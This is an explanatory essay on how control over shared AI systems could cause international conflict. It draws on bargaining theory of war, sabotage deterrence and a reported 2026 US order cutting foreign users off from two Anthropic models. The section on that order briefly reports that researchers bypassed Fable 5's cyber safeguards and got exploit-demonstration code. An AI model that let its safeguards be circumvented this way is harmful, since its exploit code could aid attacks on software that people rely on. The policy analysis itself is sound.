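# Control over shared AI systems as a source of international conflict

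## Why states might fight over one AI system

A shared AI system is one that several states depend on. A group of governments could jointly pay for, own and run such a system under agreed rules. In other cases, one state or company controls a system that the others only use. Joint ownership of an advanced AI system so far exists mainly in proposals. Dependence on a system that someone else controls is already common, since people, firms and ministries in many countries use models that a handful of companies train and run. In June 2026, a US order cut off the foreign users of one of those companies, Anthropic.

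Dependence would be much deeper with artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do essentially all economically useful work that people do, though definitions vary. A country that ran its hospitals, factories and armed forces on another country's AGI would have to worry about every later decision made by whoever controlled it. The dependent country could ask for a promise, such as a vote or a guarantee of supply, but the party making the promise might later become strong enough to break it. Political scientists have studied this problem for decades as a cause of war.

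### Control, access and benefits

Access to an AI system is permission to use it. A share of the benefits means money, cheap services, or the medicines and designs that the system helps produce. Control is the power to decide what developers train the system to do, who may use it, and when to change it or switch it off. A state can have full access and a tenth of the profits without having any control. The government that controls the system can then withdraw that access and stop paying those profits whenever it chooses.

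Control also comes in pieces, and different parties may hold them:

- Training aims. Developers write down how a model should behave, in a document often called a constitution or model specification, and train the model to fit it. Whoever approves the document settles whose instructions prevail when users disagree.
- Model weights, the numbers learned in training that make up a model. Anyone who has them and enough chips can run the model without asking.
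- Compute, meaning the chips and data centres needed to train and run AI models. The state where a data centre stands can seize it or cut its power. Distance may not protect a buyer of chips either: Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, propose firmware that would disable a chip once someone moved it across an unauthorised border.
- Deployment, or who may use which version, for what, and at what price.
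- Updates. A government that tested a model in spring has no assurance about the version its ministries will be using in autumn.
- Shut-off.

Any of these can serve as a chokepoint, a part of a shared system through which one state can cut others off. Holding one piece may be of little use without another. For example, a state with a copy of the weights cannot use them without a data centre to run them in. Being able to stop a system also does not enable a state to keep it running. If five governments can each turn the system off, none of them can guarantee that it will stay on.

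### The bargaining theory of war

Wars destroy lives and property, and both sides know this beforehand. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argues that any account of war between rational states has to explain why they fight anyway. If two governments can foresee roughly how a war would go, they could agree now to divide what they are disputing to match that outcome and avoid the destruction.

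Fearon illustrates the point with two players who have to divide $100. Either can start a war that costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking everything. War is then worth $30 to each player (half of $100, less $20), so both prefer any split that gives each of them at least $31. More generally, let A win a war with probability p, and let war cost the two sides c_A and c_B, measured as fractions of what is at stake. Both sides prefer peace whenever A's share lies between p − c_A and p + c_B. This range widens as the costs of war rise. The result assumes that neither leader enjoys gambling for its own sake, that the stakes can be divided, and that both sides accept that some true probability of victory exists.

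Because a deal that both states would prefer to war is still available, they will fight only if something prevents them from finding that deal or relying on it. Common explanations of war often leave this out. The absence of a world government does not by itself make states fight, and neither does a belief that victory would be worth fighting for.

Private information can prevent states from finding a settlement they both prefer to war. Leaders know things about their own strength and resolve that their rivals do not. Suppose two states are dividing $100, and each is sure it would win a war and values war at $80 after its costs. No division of the $100 satisfies both. Talking does not easily resolve the disagreement, because a weak state gains by claiming to be strong, and a strong state may lose its advantage by proving its strength. For example, a government might have an unreleased model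 that can break into a rival's military networks. Demonstrating the model would let the rival fix the vulnerabilities, but if the government keeps it secret, the rival will bargain as though it did not exist.

Some stakes might be hard to divide. The usual example is a throne, which only one prince can occupy. A shared AI system is partly like this, because developers can train a single model to follow only one rule about whose orders prevail when two member governments give contrary instructions. Fearon thought that indivisibility rarely explains a war, since states can pay compensation, trade one issue against another, take turns or draw lots. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argued that it never does so on its own. If A would win an indivisible prize in war six times out of ten, a lottery that gives A the prize with probability 0.6 offers both sides the same odds without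 the destruction. But neither side has any assurance that the loser of the draw will accept the result. For example, if two states drew lots for the right to write a model's specification, the loser could retrain the model anyway if the data centres were on its territory.

That leaves the commitment problem, in which a deal fails because one side will later be strong enough to break it and cannot credibly promise not to. This can happen even if nobody bluffs or miscalculates. Its best-known form is preventive war, in which a state attacks now because it expects to be weaker later. In Fearon's account, the declining state attacks because it "fears the peace it will have to accept" once its rival has grown stronger, even if it doesn't expect to be invaded. His example is the 1991 Gulf War. If Iraq had gone on from Kuwait to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would not have invaded the United States,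 but it would have gained great leverage over a country that relied on oil. This is the historical case closest to a shared AI system, because the danger was dependence on a supplier.

Agreement is also harder to reach when the thing under negotiation is itself a source of power. In 1939 the Soviet Union demanded some small islands in the Gulf of Finland, which Stalin seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they expected him to use the islands to press for more, and the Winter War followed. Control over an AI system poses a similar problem, because whatever one side concedes makes the other stronger in later talks.

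Concessions that shift military power do not always lead to war. Powell describes a later model of Fearon's in which the two sides never fight so long as each small concession shifts the military odds only slightly. The stronger state takes a little at a time, and at each step the weaker one does equally well by yielding or fighting. War requires a concession that shifts the odds sharply, such as a mile of territory that includes the only mountain pass. Transferring a complete copy of the weights of a frontier AI model (one of the most capable at a given time) seems likely to have a similar effect. States can transfer hours of use in amounts as small as they like, which may be a reason to begin with those.

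### A worked example

Suppose states A and B are dividing ten years of benefits worth 100 a year, or 1,000 in total. If they fight now, A wins with probability 0.6, the winner takes everything from then on, and each side loses 10 from the fighting. War is therefore worth 0.6 × 1,000 − 10 = 590 to A and 0.4 × 1,000 − 10 = 390 to B. Together that is 980, which is 20 less than they would share in peace. Any lasting split that gives B between 390 and 410, and A the rest, would avoid war because it leaves both sides at least as well off as fighting.

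Now suppose A gains control of the AI system after year one, which raises its chance of winning any later war to 0.9. At the start of year two, 900 remains, so war is worth 0.9 × 900 − 10 = 800 to A. A will therefore concede at most 100 over the remaining nine years, whatever it signed the year before. A can also give B everything from year one, another 100. Peace gives B at most 200, which is less than it expects from war now, so B prefers to fight.

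| Outcome | A receives | B receives |
|---|---|---|
| War in year one | 590 | 390 |
| Peace, with A free to use its new strength | at least 800 | at most 200 |
| Peace, with a binding 40% share for B | 600 | 400 |

A binding 40% share would restore peace and leave each side 10 better off than war does. A would sincerely agree to this in year one, but B refuses because nothing will force A to keep the agreement in year two.

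Powell's general rule is that bargaining breaks down when the amount one side could secure by force grows, from one period to the next, by more than the total that peace would save. In this example, the amount A could secure by force rises by 210, from 590 to 800, while peace would save only 20. A much smaller shift would also lead to war, because with these numbers B prefers war if A's later chance of winning will be above about 0.69.

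B does not have to be certain of the bad outcome to prefer war now. Suppose B thinks the AI may make no military difference, in which case A's odds stay at 0.6 and B can get as much as 470 from peace. Weighing 470 against 200, B prefers war now if it puts the chance of the bad outcome above roughly 30 per cent, so it can prefer war even when it thinks that outcome is unlikely.

The example also assumes that war destroys very little, and a more destructive war changes the answer. In Powell's version of the preventive-war model, fighting destroys a fraction d of everything at stake, and patient states are sure to fight only if the shift in the odds exceeds d/(1 − d). The shift has to be more than 25 percentage points if war would destroy a fifth of the stakes, and no shift is large enough if it would destroy half.

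Fearon also notes that a rising state may have reason to give away some of its new strength to avoid an attack. European powers did something similar in earlier centuries, when a state that had gained territory let its rivals take other territory as compensation. In the example, A might give B its own copy of the weights and the chips to run them, so that A's odds never reach 0.69. Most proposals for sharing AI either attempt this or try to make the 40% binding, for instance through votes or ownership shares.

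### The claim that the first project decides

People disagree about how far A's odds might rise. *AGI and World Government* (2026), a work-in-progress note from the research organisation Forethought, describes a case in which they rise almost to certainty. Whoever builds the first AGI has to choose the specification it follows. The obvious arrangement gives the project's governing board the final say, including over later changes, so the board ends up controlling the AGI and the systems it helps to build. If AI then speeds up AI research enough (an "intelligence explosion"), AGI soon leads to superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability in nearly everything. The project might then automate almost the whole economy, raise an army very quickly, disarm other powers without bloodshed and block every competing project. For a time, the people in charge of it would decide what happens to everyone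 else. It would be up to them whether to give power back, by publishing the model or handing its weights to political leaders.

In the worked example, this means a later probability of winning of 1. A would then concede 10 over nine years, exactly the cost of the war it avoids.

The note lists other possible outcomes, including one in which bottlenecks slow AI down, competitors soon catch up and governments cope. It says that the result depends on how fast the explosion goes, how long it lasts and how far a single project can manage without outside suppliers, and that nobody knows any of these. It claims only that the evidence cannot rule out an explosion that is very fast, sustained and concentrated. That makes the case worth planning for but does not show that it is likely, although the roughly 30 per cent threshold above suggests that a frightened rival may act even if it is not.

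Forethought also considers who might build the system first. A private company is the least likely to end up ruling, because its own government has far more force and can step in. If a single government ran the project, other countries might threaten war or withhold essential parts for chipmaking until they got the weights. A coalition of governments would be harder to threaten, since it would have more force and might contain the entire chip supply chain. But those same strengths would leave outsiders without the means to hold the coalition to its word. Forethought expects that the prospect of a world government would push excluded countries toward drastic action, such as stealing weights, cutting corners on safety or striking facilities. It recommends giving them major benefits and credible reassurances about their sovereignty, but says little about how to overcome the commitment problem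 and make those reassurances credible.

Thirty years after his article, Fearon disputed the premise behind such fears in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a RAND and University of Pennsylvania collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). He argues that AGI is unlikely to undo nuclear deterrence. North Korea has a tiny economy and less than half of South Korea's population, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion by far stronger states. To undo that deterrence, AGI would have to make possible either a first strike that destroyed every weapon or a nearly perfect defence. A first strike would have to find and hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stores all at once. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right without a rehearsal, against a defender that can deploy more decoys, disconnect its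 command systems from outside networks and choose its moves at random. Even clever plans need factories and organisations to carry them out. Fearon concludes that a sudden decisive advantage is not likely enough to justify either intensive arms racing or pre-emptive attack.

This argument seems right about invading a nuclear power, and it fits the arithmetic above, in which no shift in power is worth fighting over if the war would be ruinous enough. It applies much less to most countries, which have no nuclear weapons, and some of which may doubt that an ally would use its own to defend them. It also leaves open what a controller could extract by threatening to cut off a system that another country's economy depends on. Fearon grants that major armed conflict between nuclear states remains possible. Such a conflict becomes a contest over who will run the greater risk, and the risk grows with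 how intensely the two sides care about the issue. Governments might come to care intensely about who controls the AI their economies depend on.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google) and Wang expect rivals to act before any state gains a monopoly on superintelligence. A state racing to build it could lose control of it and endanger everyone, or keep control and dominate the others, so rivals have reason to sabotage the project in either case. They could start with espionage, go on to covert tampering with training data or weights, and then launch cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply. They would use missiles only later, if at all. Hendrycks and colleagues think such a project would be hard to defend, because burying a data centre would make construction take three to five times as long and insiders and hackers could still get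 in. A state that understands this should expect a bid for dominance to fail, and so should not make one. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction, and claim that it already describes the position of the AI superpowers. They apply the argument in particular to an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence, since satellites would easily spot the site and China would have every reason to act before the work was finished.

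A state with no say over a system can use sabotage as a crude way to shut it off. In the worked example, this could even do some good. If B can spend 5 in year one to wreck A's system, and A neither rebuilds it nor responds with war, the odds stay at 0.6 and the old range of bargains, from 390 to 410, is available again. Because A can foresee this, it has reason to offer B a real share from the start.

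B's threat of sabotage restrains A while the system is under construction, but it may stop working once A has the finished system and perhaps much better defences because of it. B therefore has to act early and on incomplete evidence. The threat also weakens as a state comes to depend on the shared system, because a state that runs its own hospitals and banks on the system would harm itself by sabotaging it. Sabotage is thus a more suitable deterrent for rivals outside a project than for the users of a system already in service.

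Other chapters in the collection by Kreps and colleagues give more reasons to doubt that such a standoff would be stable. Karl Mueller stresses that leaders' beliefs about a rival's AI matter as much as what it can do, so a mistaken belief in a coming advantage could provoke an attack. He also notes that covert sabotage is hard to trace, which makes it difficult to threaten retaliation. Sarah Kreps sees the greatest danger in a long period of uncertainty before AGI arrives, when states are guessing about one another's progress. A standoff that postpones superintelligence would seem to lengthen that period. Miles Brundage worries instead about speed and about developers cutting corners in a race, but he agrees that a state might feel compelled to strike first if it thought a rival was close to neutralising its nuclear deterrent. This supports Hendrycks and colleagues' forecast of attacks much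 more than their hope that the standoff would be calm.

The nuclear precedents are mixed as well. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It did not, and China tested a bomb in 1964. A government planning an AI project might reasonably conclude that rivals talk about sabotage more than they commit it, and go ahead with the project.

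Hendrycks and colleagues do not want the standoff to last for decades. They favour inspections, agreed limits and jointly held off-switches. Powell argues that a standoff costs money for as long as it lasts, so a state may come to prefer one attack to paying for deterrence indefinitely. Eisenhower wrote in 1953 that the cost of permanently deterring the Soviet Union might drive the United States either to war or to some form of dictatorship. Powell also argues that better information does not always reduce tension. In his reading, Britain went to war in 1939 after it became more certain of Hitler's aims and learned that it faced an opponent it was unwilling to satisfy. Similarly, an inspection that found a rival six months from a decisive system would remove a misunderstanding but might bring on an attack.

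### The case against expecting conflict

Most disputes between states end in bargains, as the theory predicts, and there are decent reasons to expect the same here. The gains from AI may be enormous, and money, medicines and computing time are easy to divide. The worked example gives a rough idea of how large the gains must be. Suppose that AI multiplies the value of each of the last nine years, and that a war in year one would forfeit that growth for both sides. B then chooses between 390 from war and a small share of a much larger total. Once AI slightly more than triples the yearly value, B can do better in peace even though A holds nearly all the power. This result depends heavily on the assumption that war forfeits the growth. If the winner could take over the AI and its growth, a larger prize would not make B more patient.

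Rivals may also catch up, so that control of the leading system gives only a few months' advantage. In the bargaining model, this reduces the danger if the lead is too short or too uncertain for the leader to settle matters by force, since A's odds then stay about the same. A short lead that can be used this way is as dangerous as a permanent one, because a state defeated in year two can't benefit from catching up in year three.

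Open models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, may leave no central system for a state to control. If a good open model is always close behind the best one, a country that loses access to the best loses little. The stronger party also cannot take back a published model, as it could most other concessions. But nobody can compel a developer to publish the next version, and users still need chips to run the one they have.

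States may fight over an AI system even if it would make all of them stronger, because they value some goods for relative position, and military power is the clearest example. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that states without a higher authority to protect them seek to preserve their relative power, whatever their intentions. Growth cannot raise both sides' shares of total military strength at once, so if a side's chance of winning a war equals its share, a state can grow stronger and still become less likely to win. For example, if A starts with 60 units of strength and B with 40, and AI multiplies A's strength by nine and B's by one and a half, A ends up with 540 and B with 60. B is 50% stronger than before, but its chance of winning has fallen from 40% to 10%.

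In principle A could compensate for this in some other way. But the compensation would take years, and A could stop it at any time, so the positional argument leads back to the commitment problem. The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's theory to advanced AI and reaches a similar judgement. It finds indivisible stakes the less convincing explanation and argues that private information, and especially commitment problems, create a significant risk of pre-emptive war.

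The positional reply applies less to nuclear powers because, as Fearon argues in his chapter in Kreps and colleagues, relative strength matters much less between states that can each destroy the other. Sabotage and pressure therefore seem more likely between them than deliberate all-out war. States without nuclear weapons have less protection, and the worked example largely holds for them. However, most of them could not win a war in year one either, so they would have to seek their 40% through an agreement made before the system exists.

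## The US order of June 2026 that cut off foreign users of Anthropic's models

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, an American AI company, to stop all foreigners from using its two most capable models. Within hours no customer could use them, and the government withdrew the order only after 18 days. No states had agreed to share these models. Anthropic owned them, the United States had legal power over Anthropic, and users abroad had access but no control. The United States had made no promise of access to those users' governments, so this is not strictly a case of the commitment problem. It does give a first indication of how secure access is when the controlling state changes its mind.

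### Three days from release to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests that appear to seek help with a cyberattack. It gave Mythos 5 only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, a programme that lets selected organisations find and fix flaws in their own software.

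The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time that Friday, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce, sent it as a letter. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times, gives its terms. Anthropic had to obtain a licence before giving either model to any "foreign person" anywhere in the world, and risked criminal and civil penalties if it did not. The restriction also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own staff.

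The order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so late that night it shut off both models for every customer, including Americans. Its other models kept running. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) reported that the research firm Gartner considered this the first time a government had blocked an AI model that customers were already using.

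### The security case for the order

Researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told officials about this. An unnamed official gave the government's reasons in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), saying that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release and wanted the model locked down until American national-security agencies had strengthened their defences, perhaps within a few weeks. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, wrote that Anthropic had refused to fix the bypass, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Anthropic shuts down Mythos access after sweeping U.S. order*.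 Lutnick's letter gave no reason, although one of the rules he cited concerns technology that might reach a foreign military's intelligence services.

Anthropic objected that the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, and that the bypass exposed minor flaws that other public models could also find. It later reported that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same exploit demonstration as Fable 5. The company accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but said the process should be transparent, set out in law and based on technical facts. It said this order met none of those conditions.

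The initial alarm seems reasonable. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts, and had withheld it from the public. Fable 5 differs from it only in its safeguards. A report that someone had bypassed them was serious until somebody had checked the extent of the bypass, and a short halt for checking is roughly what one would want from a regulator.

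The scope of the order is harder to defend. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (Mayer Brown, 2026) accepts that the public record supports a worry about foreign military intelligence, but finds no precedent for using that worry to require licences for every foreign person, whatever the country or purpose. As written, the order barred British and European cyber defenders from using the models but left any American free to try the same bypass. The government may have had another reason for the order, since one report said that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. But *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) notes that this account has a single source and that Anthropic says officials never raised the matter.

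A system owned by several states would also need an emergency stop. If a dangerous flaw were found, somebody would have to be able to halt the system within hours, before any council of members could meet. So its members probably shouldn't want a guarantee of uninterrupted supply, even if they could get one. They would do better to ask who decides that there is an emergency, on what evidence, and how soon the halt ends unless the members renew it. In June, the US government decided all of this alone, and Lutnick's letter applied "until further notice".

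### How access came back

Anthropic's technical staff met US officials at the Commerce Department on 15 June and spoke with them almost every day, according to a Reuters report carried by teiss. On 26 June Lutnick sent another letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). It let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to the organisations on an attached list and to their foreign employees, and let Anthropic's own foreign staff use it again, but Fable 5 stayed under the ban. Every organisation on the list was American, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

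Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. As a result, Fable 5 now refuses more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June.

| From | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | General public | A small number of Glasswing partners |
| Late on 12 June | No customers | No customers |
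| 26 June | No customers | Approval for listed US organisations |
| 1 July | Users worldwide | Listed US organisations, with talks on adding others |

The version with fewer safeguards came back first. This makes sense if the government cared mainly about who was using the model, since it could approve a short list of companies but could not vet the general public. An allied government's access to a model may therefore depend less on its need for the model, or on the model's general safety, than on whether the controlling state has put that ally on an approved list.

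The US government also gained influence from the talks. Anthropic promised to give it more access to powerful models and their safeguards before release, notify it promptly of serious bypasses, and provide computing power for the government's own tests. In a post reproduced in Republic World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*, Lutnick announced that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. Ten days before the ban, President Trump had signed an executive order that made such reviews voluntary and ruled out a licensing system.

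### How other governments fared

Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, but Britain got no special treatment. Downing Street lobbied for an exemption in the days after the order, but a source told the Telegraph that there was "zero chance" of one, according to City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*. US officials indicated that any relaxation would more likely apply globally. These accounts rest on unnamed sources, but they fit what happened, since Britain regained access to Fable 5 at the same time as everyone else.

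Reports conflict about what the European Union lost. After a meeting in San Francisco on 29 May, Anthropic had invited the European Commission to arrange access to Mythos for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The Next Web (2026) lists ENISA among the bodies that the order cut off, and Chatham House writes that the EU lost access. But an ENISA official had confirmed in early June that the agency had no active access, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026) reports that the Commission said on 1 July that the invitation had "not yet concretely materialized in effective access". ENISA therefore seems to have lost the prospect of access to Mythos rather than a service it was using. The Commission said it would step up its talks with Anthropic and that in the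 meantime it had a rival model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber.

G7 leaders met in Evian, France, three days after the order. The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a 'trusted partners' route to America's top AI models* reports that several delegations raised with Lutnick the idea of a "trusted partners" scheme, which would let allied countries or companies use the best American models. French president Emmanuel Macron called the American reaction "in some regards strictly nationalist" (Grenada Chronicle). Canadian prime minister Mark Carney was milder, telling reporters that nobody had done anything wrong, but that it would be wrong to accept the situation and fail to diversify (Fortune, 2026).

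A trusted-partner scheme would give allies access but leave control with Washington, which would still decide who counted as trusted. Lutnick kept the right to alter the list of 26 June "at any time". The United Arab Emirates asked for something closer to control. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister, said in Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) that trusted partners should be "included in the process", applying similar standards together instead of having rules imposed on them. He did not say what would happen if the partners disagreed, which is when a say in the process would matter most.

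The affair strengthened existing plans for technological sovereignty, meaning less reliance on foreign suppliers. The EU had already launched an initiative in early June, with large increases in data centres and chip production. Brookings traces much of the wider movement to distrust of American technology and the American government, and argues that the cut-off added to it. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told Axios that freely downloadable Chinese models would make an attractive backup for some purposes. He added that no other country, including China, had enough data centres or chip production to make the Trump administration reconsider.

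European governments acted as if they agreed with him. In late June, with the restrictions still in place, the EU and several of its members joined Pax Silica, an American-led arrangement to secure supplies of chips and critical minerals. An executive at Cohere, a Canadian AI company, told Axios that governments meant to work with American suppliers where they could and "build around what we can't". Few governments can do much more soon unless they pay for an independent system of their own.

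### Weaponized interdependence

*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) offers a theory of such episodes. It argues that global networks tend to concentrate around a few hubs because each new bank or internet company gains most by connecting where others already are. A state with legal authority over a hub can gather information about everyone who passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect. It can also cut others off, which they call the chokepoint effect. To do either, the state needs jurisdiction over the hub, and laws and agencies that can compel the hub's operator to act, so a large economy alone is not enough.

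Their main financial example is SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative owned by banks, which carries the messages banks use to tell one another to move money. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT's records by subpoena to trace terrorist funding. In March 2012 the EU, whose law binds SWIFT, made it disconnect Iranian banks that were under EU sanctions, while members of the US Congress threatened it with US penalties. Most of those banks returned only in 2016, after Iran had accepted limits on its nuclear programme. In March 2022, within a week of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the EU gave SWIFT ten days to remove seven Russian banks. At first the EU spared Sberbank and Gazprombank, largely because Europeans paid for Russian oil and gas through them.

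SWIFT's shared ownership did not protect the banks it disconnected, because the cooperative had to obey the law of the place where it operates. Members of a jointly owned AI system could presumably also lose the system to an order from its host country, even if their voting power was carefully balanced. Sberbank kept its access for a time because the states ordering the disconnections needed the bank too.

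Anthropic fits the theory well as a chokepoint. Foreign users sent their requests to a company under American jurisdiction, and export law allowed the government to compel it. Anthropic fits less well as a means of surveillance. It keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to study bypasses, and has agreed to give the US government its reports on misuse before it publishes them. This is much less than officials reading foreign ministries' requests, and there is no evidence that they did so. But a government that relies on a foreign model leaves a record of its questions with a company that another state can compel.

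The cut-off was also much cruder than those at SWIFT, which can remove a single bank and leave others connected. Because Anthropic could not tell foreigners from Americans, the government's order also cut off American companies, which had good reason to complain. This gave foreign users some accidental protection. Better identity checks would remove that protection and let a state impose the next ban with less harm to its own companies.

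### Why nobody fought over it

The order led to complaints and lobbying but no threats of force, as the bargaining theory of war would have predicted. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so no hospital or army depended on it, and most of those affected were US allies who could expect to get the models back. A commentary published by IAPP, a professional body for privacy specialists, argued on similar grounds that the episode was a security problem that needed governance, not a "kill switch" for Europe, since Anthropic's other models stayed available. The commentary is right about the size of the loss, but the same letter could have covered the older models too, and such an order would do far more damage in a country whose public services ran on them.

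The ban ended through talks between the US government and an American company over a technical fix that the company could supply. No other government was a party to the talks. Britain asked for an exemption and did not get one, no trusted-partner scheme had been published by the time the controls ended, and the first organisations to regain access were all American. Allied pressure may have hastened the lifting without leaving a public trace, but there is no public record of a foreign government winning back access by bargaining for it. The case is therefore weak evidence that states can settle disputes over control peacefully, because states hardly bargained with each other.

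Washington had its own reasons to settle quickly. It was running a programme to sell American AI abroad, and Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, argued in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) that the sudden removal of the best models showed that those in charge no longer cared about the programme's strategy. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public. Even without a binding promise, a supplier has some incentive to behave well if its customers can leave. In June 2026 most of them could easily switch to a slightly weaker model, but a country that had spent ten years building its administration around one system could not, and its supplier would know that.

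### The power Commerce kept

The order's legal basis was uncertain, and it remained so after the order was lifted. Export controls were developed for goods and files that cross a border, but a hosted model stays on the company's servers, and only questions and answers travel. To reach foreigners inside the United States, Commerce relied on the concept of a "deemed export", under which releasing controlled technology to a foreign national on American soil counts as sending it to that person's home country.

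It is doubtful that a user who types a question has received any technology. Mayer Brown points out that Commerce had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that legislators thought Commerce lacked that power. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that a Fable user never sees the weights or the source code. The essay considers Commerce's likely reply, which is that users can distil a model by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers, and so gradually gain something like possession of it. The reply has some force as a security argument. It is weaker in law, because the deemed-export rule leaves out ordinary compiled software, which engineers can also take apart with enough work. An Anthropic customer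 with employees in Canada sued on 23 June to overturn the order. Commerce lifted the controls a week later.

Officials have not treated the lifting as a retreat. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau that administers export controls, told a House committee that other departments had not reviewed the order and had not needed to. Letters of this kind, unlike ordinary licence applications, do not require sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments. When a member asked how the government could make the next AI company cooperate with a voluntary scheme, Kessler said that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal", according to S&P Global (2026).

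OpenAI had already adapted. On 26 June, at the government's request, it released its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials, and described this as a short-term step before wider release. This required no ban, so a foreign government that would otherwise have received the models on the first day had to wait but had no order to protest against.

In November the Commerce Department extended its control over computing power with a rule on remote access to advanced American chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the rule as a way to stop restricted users from renting, in third countries, the chips they may not buy. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the rule binds data-centre operators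 outside the United States and departs from the government's earlier advice that providing computing capacity was not an export. A country that owns a data centre full of American chips may therefore need US permission to rent them to, say, a Chinese company. The rule also deleted a published control on exporting the weights of advanced models, which the Trump administration had never enforced.

The Emirates had a particular interest in these changes. On 14 July, less than two weeks after Sharaf's remarks appeared, Commerce lifted its restrictions on sending advanced AI chips there and put the country in the same category as long-standing NATO allies, Just Security reported. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the November rule imposed a new licence requirement on advanced chips bound for the Emirates, except for deals involving only pre-approved companies.

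## The Baruch Plan of 1946 and plans for a single world AI project

The measures of 2026 left control with Washington, but in 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, its government offered to give up much more. It proposed that an international authority control every dangerous part of the nuclear industry, after which the United States would dispose of its bombs. The Soviet Union rejected the offer and tested its own bomb in 1949. Some plans for AI also propose a single owner for the whole world, and they too would require agreement on which side gives up its advantage first.

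### The Acheson–Lilienthal report

In January 1946 the United Nations set up an Atomic Energy Commission to work out how to control the new technology. To prepare the American position, Secretary of State James Byrnes appointed a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson. The committee gave most of the work to five consultants. David Lilienthal, head of a large public power agency, chaired the group, and the physicist Robert Oppenheimer was its best-known member. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) doubted that inspectors could enforce a promise not to build bombs while each state kept its own uranium plants. They wanted an Atomic Development Authority to own the world's uranium mines and run the plants that produce material for bombs. States and companies could keep safer activities, such as small research reactors, under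 licence.

Single ownership would make cheating easier to recognise. If only the Authority could lawfully separate uranium, anyone else's separation plant would be a violation, and inspectors would not have to judge what its owner intended to use it for.

The consultants also planned for the possibility that a country would seize the Authority's plants on its territory. They accepted that the Authority could not defend a plant against the host country's army, and that a UN guard would be little more than a token. They therefore proposed spreading plants and stockpiles among countries in a "strategic balance". For example, if the Authority ran similar plants in four countries and one country seized its plant, the other three would know at once and could take over theirs, so the seizure would bring no decisive lead. The Authority would also keep its stockpiles small and, where practicable,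 in forms unsuited to bombs, which would give the other countries more time to respond.

This deals with the commitment problem without relying on good faith. It resembles the earlier suggestion that a rising state might give its rival a copy of the weights, along with the chips to run them. But it protects only countries that have a plant or an ally with one, and a country that had prepared in secret would still start ahead.

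The transition to international control was harder to balance. Barnard and colleagues expected the American monopoly to fade within five to twenty years in any case. In their plan, the Authority would begin with uranium supplies, and the United States would release its knowledge in stages, with the design of the bomb last. They left most of the timetable to negotiators and set no date for the United States to stop making bombs. If the plan collapsed partway, they wrote, the United States would "at all times be in a favorable position". They meant this to reassure Americans, but the government published the report, so Soviet officials could read that they would be the weaker side throughout the transition.

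### What Baruch changed

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier acceptable to Congress, to present the American plan to the UN commission. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) reports that Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for the consultants. He left more of the mining and refining to private industry and insisted on a survey of Soviet resources as a first step.

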